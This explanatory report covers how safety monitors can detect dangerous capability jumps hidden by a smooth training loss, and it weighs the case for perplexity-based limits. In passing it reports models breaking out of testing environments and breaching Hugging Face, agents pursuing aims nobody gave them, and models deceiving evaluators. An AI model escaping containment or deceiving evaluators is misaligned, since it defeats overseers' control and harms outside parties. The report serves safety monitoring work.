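# Detecting dangerous capability jumps during training when the overall loss looks smooth

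## What a training run shows and what the monitor is looking for

A dangerous capability jump occurs when a language model gains, within a short part of its training, an ability that could help someone cause serious harm. Developers follow training mainly through the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss averaged over a large body of text falls smoothly for weeks, but *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss on single words and word fragments often falls abruptly. A group of these abrupt falls can mark a new ability. The monitor responsible for catching the jump is usually a safety team inside the developer, and sometimes an outside evaluator who has to judge afterwards whether that team looked properly.

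### Prediction, loss and the training curve

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Vocabularies are large. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation for a family of downloadable models, reports one of 201,088 tokens. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is already the right answer.

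Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and one looks up the probability *p* that it gave to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of *p*:

$$\ell = -\ln p$$

Suppose that early in training the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.02. The loss on that token is then 3.9 nats, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Later the model gives it a probability of 0.4, which is twenty times as high, and the loss falls by 3.0 nats to 0.9. A probability of 1 would bring the loss to zero. A model that gave equal probability to all 201,088 tokens would have a loss of 12.2 nats at every position.

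The aggregate loss is the mean of these values over all *N* tokens of a large test text:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

Researchers also call the loss *L* cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*, so a loss of 3.9 nats corresponds to choosing among about 50 equally likely tokens. The test text, or validation set, has to stay out of the training data, since otherwise a low loss could come from memorised passages. It also has to stay the same between measurements, so that a change in the loss reflects a change in the model. OpenAI followed both rules when it published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on one held-out dataset from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures, which compare different models over several years, whereas a monitor applies the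 same procedure to successive states of a single model.

Plotted against the amount of training so far, *T*, the aggregate loss follows a power law once an unruly opening stretch is over:

$$L(T) = E + kT^{-\alpha}$$

Here *E* is a floor that more training does not remove, and *k* and *α* are positive constants that researchers fit to the measurements. Each doubling of *T* shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same factor, so the curve drops steeply at first and then more and more slowly. The curve is nearly a straight line when the floor is subtracted and both axes are logarithmic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, warns that the slope differs between regimes and that the law is a local empirical model that may not hold elsewhere.

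Similar curves appear when one compares separate models of different sizes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computation, and that doubling the parameter count multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would cut the loss by only 40 percent.

During the run, the developer's software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one point in training. Engineers need them to restart the run after a hardware failure. A monitor can load a checkpoint on separate machines and measure its loss on any text, inspect its internals, or train a copy of it further, all without disturbing the main run.

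### Pretraining and post-training

All of this describes pretraining, the first and longest exposure to text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes it as training a predictor on a very large corpus, and treats most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. Post-training follows and consists of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, and the pretraining loss does not depend on it. Raschka similarly says that models gain knowledge in pretraining and become able to access it through post-training.

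The division matters to a monitor for two reasons. First, the pretraining curve can't show an ability that the model first acquires in reinforcement learning, because pretraining has ended by then. Second, a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining only continues text. It may answer a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web, and it can fail a test of something it would do well after a little fine-tuning. Evaluators therefore rely on elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools or light fine-tuning to bring out the best the model can do.

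### Which capabilities count as dangerous

Most large AI developers have published safety frameworks, policies that set out how they will test their models for severe risks and respond to the results. The dangers they name overlap heavily. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, lists assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the automation of sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common concerns. Automated AI research is a concern because a model that does research at the level of a human expert could speed up the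 development of even more capable models.

Nine of the twelve frameworks use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A threshold typically describes what a person could do with the model's help, or what the model could do alone. A loss curve doesn't measure these abilities directly, so a monitor always needs a way to infer them from prediction error.

### Why the date of arrival matters before any release

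Much of the testing under these frameworks happens shortly before a model is released. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that such tests prevent many harms but come too late for others. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars because a car endangers people once it is on the road, whereas a model's weights are dangerous even if the developer never plans to release them. Anyone who steals the weights also gets the model's dangerous ability. Stopping the run does not remove this risk, since the weights remain on the developer's disks, and every checkpoint saved after the ability has formed adds another copy that could be stolen.

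METR's other main concern is internal use. Developers use new models internally before customers get access. An employee could misuse one, or a model acting as an autonomous agent could pursue aims that nobody gave it, and METR notes that this could happen even during training or fine-tuning. Harm has since come from inside a laboratory. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed warning signs before models broke out of their testing environments and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

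Responding to a new ability also takes time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a thorough assessment of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the early results look bad. Tightening security and access controls adds to that time. A developer who learns of an ability only when training ends has to do all this after the finished weights already exist.

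Some dangers are more urgent to detect than others. The Forum points out that misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide deployment, so a developer can deal with it closer to release. It sees more reason to look early when a model might take unexpected actions even in a controlled setting, deceive its evaluators, or be especially useful to a sophisticated adversary who could steal the weights. A biological capability can belong to either group, depending on whether the concern is an amateur using the released model or a state stealing the weights.

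Developmental interpretability is the study of how a network's internal mechanisms form from checkpoint to checkpoint. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) compares auditing a finished model to an autopsy, and hopes that researchers who watch a mechanism form during training could intervene before an unwanted one is complete. They would need signals early and reliable enough to act on, and finding those is much harder than describing the process in hindsight.

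### Onset, lead time, miss and false alarm

To judge whether a monitoring method works, we need to know when the event it is supposed to catch occurred. The onset of a capability is the first point in training at which the model, under a fixed elicitation procedure, meets a criterion chosen in advance, such as answering 60 percent of a fixed set of problems correctly. Choosing the criterion in advance keeps the people running the monitor from moving the onset to match the alarm.

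A transition is a drop in the loss of a token, or of a group of tokens, that is concentrated in a short part of training. The centre of a token's main transition is its learning time. A transition and an onset can happen at different times, because an onset concerns performance rather than prediction. For example, if the model gives each correct token in a five-token answer a probability of 0.4, the loss per token has already fallen to 0.9 nats, but the model will write the whole answer correctly only about once in a hundred attempts.

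An alarm is any signal that the monitor has agreed beforehand to treat as a warning. Its lead time is the amount of training between the alarm and the onset it warned of, measured in tokens or days. A miss is an onset that no alarm preceded. An alarm after the onset may still help limit the damage, but the onset counts as a miss.

False alarms are harder to define. If the capability eventually arrives, any premature alarm can be described as early detection, so a method that raised an alarm at the first checkpoint of every run would have a long lead time and no misses. An alarm therefore counts as false only if the capability never arrives in that run. Counting false alarms requires such runs. Researchers can create them deliberately, as "capability-blocked runs", by designing the training so that the capability cannot form, for example by removing the data that the skill requires.

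### An invented run

Developers seldom publish token-by-token records of their largest runs, so the run below is invented, and its round numbers are only for arithmetic. The scale is plausible, since OpenAI says it pretrained its gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens.

| Feature of the invented run | Value |
|---|---|
| Training data | 10 trillion tokens |
| Duration | 100 days at constant speed |
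| Checkpoints | one every 100 billion tokens, hence one a day and 100 in all |
| Validation set | 10 million held-out tokens, the same ones at every checkpoint |
| Skill group | 10,000 of those tokens, or one in a thousand, whose prediction depends on one skill |

The skill might be, for example, a particular kind of calculation. A model must be able to do the calculation to accurately predict the tokens that state its result.

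With daily checkpoints, the monitor can date an onset only to within a day. If an alarm sounds at checkpoint 52 and the model first passes the criterion at checkpoint 60, the lead time is eight days, or 800 billion tokens. A two-week assessment started at the alarm would finish six days after the onset. For the assessment to finish by the day of the onset, the alarm would have to sound 1.4 trillion tokens before it, which is a seventh of the whole run.

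The calendar also shows why a power law looks flat late in training. Going from 100 to 200 billion tokens takes one day, while the last doubling, from 5 to 10 trillion, takes fifty. Both doublings shrink the part of the loss above the floor by the same fraction.

Measurement takes little compute or storage by comparison. The validation set holds as many tokens as the run processes in about nine seconds. Storing the loss of every validation token, at four bytes each, takes 40 megabytes per checkpoint and 4 gigabytes for the run. Keeping only the average saves almost no storage, and the developer can then recover the individual values only if the old checkpoints still exist.

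### The order of the monitor's work

The monitor starts with the average loss, which the developer already records and which shows whether the run as a whole is on its expected course. Next, the monitor builds loss slices. A slice is the loss averaged over a small, chosen set of tokens, such as the answers to one kind of question. There should be at least one slice for each dangerous capability that people have identified. Since nobody can identify them all, the monitor also searches the remaining tokens for groups whose loss drops at about the same time, then tries to work out what skill the tokens in each group have in common.

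Slices and searches detect a change once prediction has begun to improve. To get earlier warning, the monitor looks for precursors, which are measurable structures or behaviours that form before a capability and are needed for it. Some precursors are inside the network and never appear in the loss on the skill itself.

Any of these signals can justify testing a checkpoint for the ability in question, with proper elicitation. Only such tests can establish that an onset has taken place. The monitor compares the test scores with an alert threshold, which is set below the capability threshold so that the model should reach it first. Once a checkpoint passes the alert threshold, the developer has to decide whether to tighten security, restrict who may use the model, or stop the run.

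## How an average can hide a jump

Suppose that the model in the invented run acquires the skill behind the group of 10,000 validation tokens, and that the loss on each of those tokens falls by 3 nats. For those tokens the change is dramatic, since the model now gives the right continuation twenty times the probability it gave before. The average over all 10 million validation tokens barely moves:

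$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 3}{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.003 \text{ nats}$$

Whether anyone would notice 0.003 nats depends on how fast the average is already falling. Under the power law, the average falls by about *αR/T* from one checkpoint to the next, where *R* is the reducible loss (the part above the floor) and *T* counts checkpoints. If *R* is 0.5 nats at checkpoint 50, midway through the run, and *α* is 0.3, the ordinary decline is 0.3 × 0.5 / 50, which is also 0.003 nats. The value of *R* is only an assumption, but the exponent is realistic. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits exponents very close to 1/3 to the training curves of Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, and cites an exponent of 0.28 from the 2022 study behind the Chinchilla scaling laws.

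A jump that takes place between two checkpoints therefore doubles the decline for one interval. If the jump takes five intervals, it adds a fifth to each, and someone looking at the plot would see nothing unusual. The timing matters too, because the ordinary decline shrinks as the run goes on:

| Checkpoint | Reducible loss (nats) | Ordinary decline per interval (nats) | Size of the 0.003-nat jump relative to that decline |
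|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.024 | one eighth |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.003 | equal |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.0012 | two and a half times |

Measurement noise plays a smaller part than one might expect, because the validation tokens never change. If each token's loss changes between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and if the changes are independent, the average change has a standard error of 0.5/√10,000,000, or 0.00016 nats. The jump is almost twenty times as large. (Tokens in the same document do move together, and a change in the learning rate can shift all of them at once, so the real error is bigger.)

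The harder problem is that the average combines the losses on all tokens. Suppose the average loss over 10 million tokens falls by 0.006 nats instead of the expected 0.003. The average can't show whether the extra decline came from 10,000 tokens improving by an extra 3 nats each or from all 10 million improving by an extra 0.003 each.

### Some tokens improve while others get worse

The arithmetic so far treats the rest of the validation set as a steady background. In real training, many tokens get worse while others improve. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much of this movement cancels. Let *M* be the average size of the change in a token's loss between two checkpoints, ignoring its direction, and let *D* be the share of that movement that cancels in the average. The change in the aggregate loss is then

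$$|\Delta L| = M(1 - D)$$

They trained models of 14 million to 472 million parameters and compared the losses at each step *t* with those at step 2*t*. Early in training, the average loss abruptly began to fall more slowly. Over that stretch, *M* fell from 0.75 to 0.5, while *D* rose from 0.5 to 0.95. By the formula, the change in average loss shrank from about 0.38 nats to 0.025, although the loss on each token still changed by half a nat on average.

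Mircea and colleagues explain this by competition between tokens, in which changing the weights to improve the model's prediction of one set of tokens increasingly harms its prediction of another. *D* gets smaller when the two checkpoints are further apart, so part of the movement is short-lived. They also found less cancellation in the larger models once the slowdown was over, so there may be less in a frontier model than in these small ones. But the average loss can still be almost flat while the losses on individual tokens change a great deal.

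### Many small steps add up to a smooth curve

Wang and colleagues asked why the average loss follows a power law. They considered whether the cause was the optimisation process as a whole, a power law in each token's loss, or the model learning different tokens at different times. Their evidence favours the last explanation.

They recorded the loss on every token of a fixed validation set at successive checkpoints, then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that passes from one level to another, to each token *i*:

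$$\ell_i(a) \approx \frac{\Delta_i}{1 + e^{\lambda_i (a-\tau_i)}} + \ell_i^{\text{post}}$$

Here *a* is the position in training and *τ* is the learning time, the centre of the drop. The size of the drop is *Δ*, and the loss settles at *ℓ*<sup>post</sup> afterwards. A larger sharpness *λ* means a faster drop. Wang and colleagues allow *Δ* to be negative, so the same curve can describe a token whose loss rises.

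The slope of the sigmoid gives the rate at which the token's loss is falling:

$$-\frac{d\ell_i}{da} \approx \frac{\Delta_i\lambda_i}{4}\,\text{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i(a-\tau_i)}{2}\right)$$

This is a hump centred on the learning time, with an area equal to the total drop. Wang and colleagues call it a learning pulse. Far from its learning time, a token contributes almost nothing to the decline of the average, because the model has yet to learn it or its loss has already dropped.

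Next they shifted the pulses so that their centres coincided. Tokens that the model learned early and tokens that it learned late turned out to have pulses of nearly the same average shape. The kind of text made little difference either. Across seven categories, including code, mathematics and general web pages, the cosine similarity between the category's average pulse and the overall average was at least 0.999, where 1 means an identical shape. One can then replace all the individual pulses with a single template *g* and describe the rest by the learning-time spectrum *p*(*τ*), which records how many tokens have their learning time at each point:

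$$-\frac{dL}{da} \approx \int p(\tau)\, g(a-\tau)\, d\tau$$

This operation, called a convolution, places a copy of the template at every learning time and adds up the copies. If the template is narrow compared with the stretch over which *p* changes, the sum follows *p*. Wang and colleagues found that *p* falls off roughly as a power law. If it falls as *τ*<sup>−(1+*α*)</sup>, the average declines at a rate proportional to *a*<sup>−(1+*α*)</sup>. Integrating this rate gives a reducible loss proportional to *a*<sup>−*α*</sup>, which is the familiar smooth curve.

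In the invented run, the ordinary mid-run decline of 0.003 nats a day adds up to 30,000 nats over the whole validation set. The median drop that Wang and colleagues measured was about 0.8 nats. At that size, some 37,000 tokens have to go through their transitions every day to keep the average on its usual course. The assumed jump of 3 nats also looks large next to that median. If 10,000 tokens each dropped by 0.8 nats instead, they would add only about a quarter to a single day's decline.

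Wang and colleagues tested the formula on more than 110 training runs. To measure the effect of data, they trained a 290-million-parameter model 50 times on between 1 and 35 billion tokens. To measure the effect of size, they trained 60 models of up to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. In the longest run, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. The formula reproduced the measured decline in all three cases. The longest run is the most relevant to monitoring because it follows one model through time, while the other experiments compare separate runs.

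A test on artificial data supports the causal claim. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, all equally common, and measured the loss only on the answer. The model mastered shorter expressions before longer ones. The average loss fell in a nearly straight line instead of following the power law seen in natural text. This would be expected if the mix of easy and hard material determines the shape of the average.

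### Doubts about the shared step

At least one study of single tokens did not find sigmoids. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* tracked the validation losses of OLMo-2, an open model, over several training budgets. The single-token curves were noisy and varied greatly, with no obvious common form, though a power law fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The familiar smooth law appeared only after averaging over enough tokens.

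Both studies find that the average is smoother than its parts, but they differ on how often a part contains a step. The match between the formula and the average loss doesn't show which is right, because gradual curves fitted to each token could also add up to that average. The examples and the aligned pulses are better evidence for steps. But fitting a sigmoid to a noisy, gradual decline will also produce a learning time, so a monitor should not infer much from the learning time of a single token.

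Liu and colleagues explain the smooth curve in another way, without assuming a spread of learning times. Their explanation depends on softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. To give one token a probability near 1, the network has to move the scores far apart, but training changes them more slowly as the model gets closer to the right distribution. In their one-layer model, the spread of the scores, *β*, grows at a rate proportional to 1/*β*², so it grows as the cube root of training time. The loss is proportional to 1/*β*, which gives the exponent of 1/3 without any power law in the data.

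The arithmetic experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that this explanation is incomplete, since a model with the same softmax and the same kind of loss produced a nearly straight decline there. Liu and colleagues claim the exponent only for an intermediate stretch of training, and both mechanisms may be at work in a large model. Which mechanism makes the average smooth matters little for monitoring, because ten thousand tokens make up a thousandth of the average either way.

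### How abrupt the transitions are

The width of a transition matters more. A sigmoid takes 2 ln 9/*λ*, or about 4.4/*λ*, to go from 10 to 90 percent of its drop. Wang and colleagues report a median *λ* of 0.313, which gives a width of 14 units. They fitted the curves against training steps but do not state how many steps make one unit. The transition would be practically instantaneous if a unit is one step, but could take up a considerable part of the run if a unit is one checkpoint, so the median does not establish how abrupt a typical transition is. Wang and colleagues have released the loss curves of a million tokens and their fitting code, which someone could use to work it out.

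In the invented run, a transition with a width of 14 checkpoints would take two weeks. At its steepest point, the group of 10,000 tokens would add only 8 percent to the ordinary daily decline of the average loss. The transition would be easy to follow in the loss on those tokens alone, and it would leave days to react. A transition that finishes within a day is easier to see in the average but gives almost no warning.

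A logarithmic axis can also make a slow drop look sudden. Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same width. A drop from day 1 to day 2 of the invented run then looks as steep as a drop of the same size from day 50 to day 100. Before calling a late drop sudden, the monitor should replot it on a linear scale of tokens or days.

### Earlier records of single tokens

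Some years earlier, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) had noticed that the loss on single tokens can move differently from the average. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, they studied checkpoints of OPT, a family of open models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They sorted the validation tokens by whether their loss was falling, rising or standing still after a given point in training. The tokens whose loss stood still were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation, which the models had learned early. For some tokens, the loss kept rising in the 1.3-billion-parameter model but rose and then fell in larger models. The researchers could not find what these tokens had in common.

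In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained the same 124-million-parameter model five times, each time with different starting weights and a different shuffle of the data, and followed a million tokens in context through 222 checkpoints. The loss on single tokens often dropped and rose suddenly, and these changes came at similar points in all five runs. A token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93 percent of other tokens' curves.

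The models were trained on the same text in different orders, so a sudden improvement that comes at the same stage in every run can't be due to a particular document the model had just been trained on. Chang and colleagues infer that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others.

Their data also show that a drop in loss can mislead. Some tokens were improbable given the four words before them, yet seemed to have been learned very early. For 89 percent of these, the loss reached its lowest point within the first thousand of a million steps and then rose substantially. At that stage, the model was predicting little more than common words, and it never learned these tokens properly. A rise can mislead too. Chang and colleagues examined 269 tokens that ended with a very low loss despite a lot of forgetting during training, and in 92 percent of them a sudden rise had later reversed.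 They add that a rise need not mean the model has become worse, since it may have found a better overall distribution in which that word is less likely. A monitor should therefore not treat the first drop as proof of learning, or cancel an alarm because the loss has gone back up.

Xia and colleagues, however, found no abrupt changes in anything they examined. Other researchers had reported one in the formation of induction heads, internal circuits that copy patterns from earlier in the text. The method Xia and colleagues used for single tokens could hardly have detected an abrupt change, because it fits a straight line to each curve and gives a sudden drop the same label as a gradual decline. Their results on whole tasks are stronger evidence of gradual change. On tasks where performance seems to jump between finished models of different sizes, they found that it improved smoothly during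 training.

### The objection that jumps come from scoring

Xia and colleagues connect this result with the argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that a jump is often a product of pass/fail scoring. Many tests give a point for a completely correct answer and nothing for an almost correct one, so a model can improve steadily for a long time without earning any points, then earn many within a short period. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the measure of performance, apparent leaps between models of different sizes turned into gradual gains.

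The argument doesn't explain the transitions in token loss. Loss has no pass/fail threshold, so it can show progress long before a model gets anything right. If the probability of the correct token rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, a pass/fail test still records a failure, but the loss falls by 2.3 nats. Chang et al. and Wang et al. found sudden drops in this continuous measure at similar times in separate runs, and scoring can't have produced them.

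The objection is nevertheless right about something that matters for safety. Many dangerous tasks consist of a long series of steps, and a single mistake can ruin the whole attempt. Take a task of 50 steps, and suppose that the model succeeds at each step with the same probability *q*, independently of the others, and can't go back to correct an error. It completes the task with probability *q*<sup>50</sup>:

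| Success per step | Loss per step (nats) | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 0.93 | 0.073 | 2.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 7.7% |
| 0.97 | 0.030 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 60% |

The loss here is −ln *q*, treating each step as one token. From the top row to the bottom row, it falls by less than 0.1 nats, while the model goes from almost never completing the task to completing it more than half the time. The loss on each token can fall gradually throughout. If all 10,000 tokens in the skill group improved by this much, the aggregate loss would fall by about 0.0001 nats, or a thirtieth of a typical day's decline midway through the run.

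The jump in task success is still real, because capability thresholds describe what a model can do from beginning to end. A model that completes an attack 60 percent of the time is dangerous however gradually it got there. But the objection does lead to a better measure for monitoring, which is success per step. Someone tracking it can see it pass 0.93 and 0.95, and calculate the task success rate at 0.99, while the pass/fail score is still close to zero. A detector that only looks for abrupt drops of several nats would miss this capability.

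On real tasks, a model that notices and repairs its mistakes can have a success rate above *q*<sup>50</sup>. But if one step is much harder than the rest, the model's success rate is lower than the average over the steps suggests. For example, a model that completes one step only 10 percent of the time can complete the whole task at most 10 percent of the time.

### From a learned token to a working capability

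A capability can thus arrive without a visible transition, and a model can also go through a clear transition on the relevant tokens and still lack the capability. A loss drop of 0.8 nats, the median in the measurements by Wang and colleagues, would raise the correct token's probability from 0.2 to only 0.45. The fitted curve would then show a completed transition, but the model would still produce a different token more than half the time.

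Even a high probability on the right answer may not be enough, because performance also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Xia and colleagues measured the loss on correct and incorrect options in multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests. In a group of 12 tasks on which models improve gradually with size, the two losses fell together at first and separated only towards the end. The models had been getting better at predicting both right and wrong answers. On a slice made up of correct answers alone, the loss would have fallen for much of the run, but a monitor could not have learned from it whether the model could pick out those answers.

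Validation loss also measures the model under easier conditions than it faces in use, because the model predicts each token from the true text before it. When it carries out a task, it has to continue from its own earlier output, including any errors. The loss on the fortieth step of a written solution measures how well the model predicts that step after 39 correct ones, which it might never have written itself.

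For these reasons, the monitor needs to establish the relationship between a slice and the capability by testing, separately for each capability.

### What a stable learning order makes predictable

If models learn things in roughly the same order every time, an earlier run can help predict a later one. Chang and colleagues found this in five runs of a small model with different random seeds. Wang and colleagues compared three runs on real text and also saw drops at similar times, but they give only example tokens as evidence, with no overall figure. Xia and colleagues found that OPT models of different sizes make similar predictions once they reach the same aggregate loss. This suggests dating a skill by the aggregate loss at which it appeared rather than by the number of steps.

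A change in the training data weakens the prediction. Wang and colleagues trained their arithmetic model on two mixtures, one with equal numbers of short and long expressions and one with mostly short ones. They ranked 5,955 test examples by when each model had learned them, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.87. At that correlation, predicting an example's place in one ranking from its place in the other would typically miss by about 850 places. The rankings differed most for the examples that the models learned last.

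Many dangerous skills probably also fall late in the order. In the real-text run, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first and tokens from reasoning problems and code last. It also learned rare tokens later than common ones, and tokens that depend on a long stretch of earlier text later than those predictable from a few words. Cyberattacks and automated AI research draw heavily on code and long chains of reasoning, so the monitor's forecasts are likely to be least precise for them.

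Even if skills appear in the same order, their timing can change. Wang and colleagues paused their arithmetic model a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training, then continued with more of the examples it was just about to learn. The model reached the same target loss 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times as fast, respectively, as it did with the unchanged mixture. The individual drops came earlier but were no larger. On real text, a similar change made validation loss fall 11 percent faster. A developer who adds code to the mixture halfway through a run should therefore expect skills that depend on code to appear earlier than in the previous run, and monitoring has to account for the change as soon as it is made.

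Xia and colleagues caution that the learning curve of a particular task is still hard to predict. If a skill appeared in an earlier run, the monitor can look up what came shortly before it and watch for that. A skill that no earlier run reached has no recorded place in the order, and an old run can show only which skills the model was acquiring when training stopped.

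## What the overall loss can and cannot tell a safety monitor

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies use the loss to decide how fast they should proceed. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and to build shared safety standards on it. This is a lot to ask of an average that hardly moves when a model learns one narrow skill. But a number can be bad at showing a single skill and still be useful for other purposes, so three questions need separate answers:

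- Does a lower loss mean a more capable finished model?
- Does a particular level of loss show which abilities a model has?
- Does a smooth curve within one training run rule out a sudden new ability?

Nearly all the public evidence comes from comparing finished models, so it is less relevant to a single training run than the debate might suggest.

### The case for perplexity

Pachocki holds that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict text. If so, better prediction should be the most direct sign of progress. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the figures OpenAI published from its own history to support this view. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative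 abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

These steps are small. If the figures are in nats per token, a loss of 0.99 means the model gives the right token a geometric mean probability of 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means 47 percent. The first ChatGPT and a system that does original mathematics are therefore only ten percentage points apart on this measure, although post-training accounts for part of their difference in ability.

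As Kaplan of Anthropic restates the proposal, each developer would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate, gives four reasons for choosing loss. Loss condenses a wide range of abilities into one number. It doesn't saturate as a benchmark does once models answer nearly every question correctly. It may give early warning of abilities that no existing test measures. The developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which is an advantage if that stage brings its own risks.

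Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also has an advantage over the amount of computation in a training run, the measure lawmakers have used so far, because it reflects improvements in algorithms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Better algorithms had compensated for the smaller amount of computation.

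### Ranking finished models

Until 2024, models with lower loss generally scored higher on tests. The relationship was almost linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 between prediction error and average score in each area, even across models with different tokenizers and training data. Xia and colleagues had already found that perplexity strongly predicted performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks, regardless of model size.

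Large-scale reinforcement learning weakened the connection. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The loss attached to such a model is that of the base model underneath, from before this training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal but whose capability scores were 127 and 149. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心 reports the same pattern in several other models:

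| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses aren't comparable because the companies used different test texts. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scored 12 points higher.

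Epoch AI, which maintains the public index, found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 amounts to about a year and a half of progress, whereas the loss fell by 0.002 nats.

The size of a drop in loss does not determine the size of the gain in capability. From Anthropic's Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the capability score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.2 to the internal model of November 2026, the loss fell six times as much, by 0.012, and the score rose by 6.9 points. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

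How much do models improve when the loss stays the same? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, published in November 2026, estimated this from 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula:

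$$\text{ECI} \approx a + b \cdot \text{log-perplexity} + c \cdot \text{release date}$$

The constant *c*, the improvement over time among models with equal loss, is estimated at 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52 percent) would have continued at constant perplexity. The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores, and loss still helps predict scores once the release date is known.

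Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers to the closed models of the leading companies. It might transfer least well under an actual cap on perplexity, because developers would then put all their effort into post-training and longer reasoning. Suppose a developer tested a model last year and found it harmless. By this estimate, a new base model with exactly the same loss would score about 7 points higher after this year's post-training, so the matching loss doesn't justify skipping the tests. Someone who had stolen the old base weights could also apply the newer methods to them.

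### Abilities that appear at a certain loss

A stronger claim is that particular abilities appear at particular levels of loss. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes performed about equally well when their pretraining loss was equal. On some tasks, performance was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, then began to improve. The pattern remained when they replaced pass/fail scoring with continuous measures.

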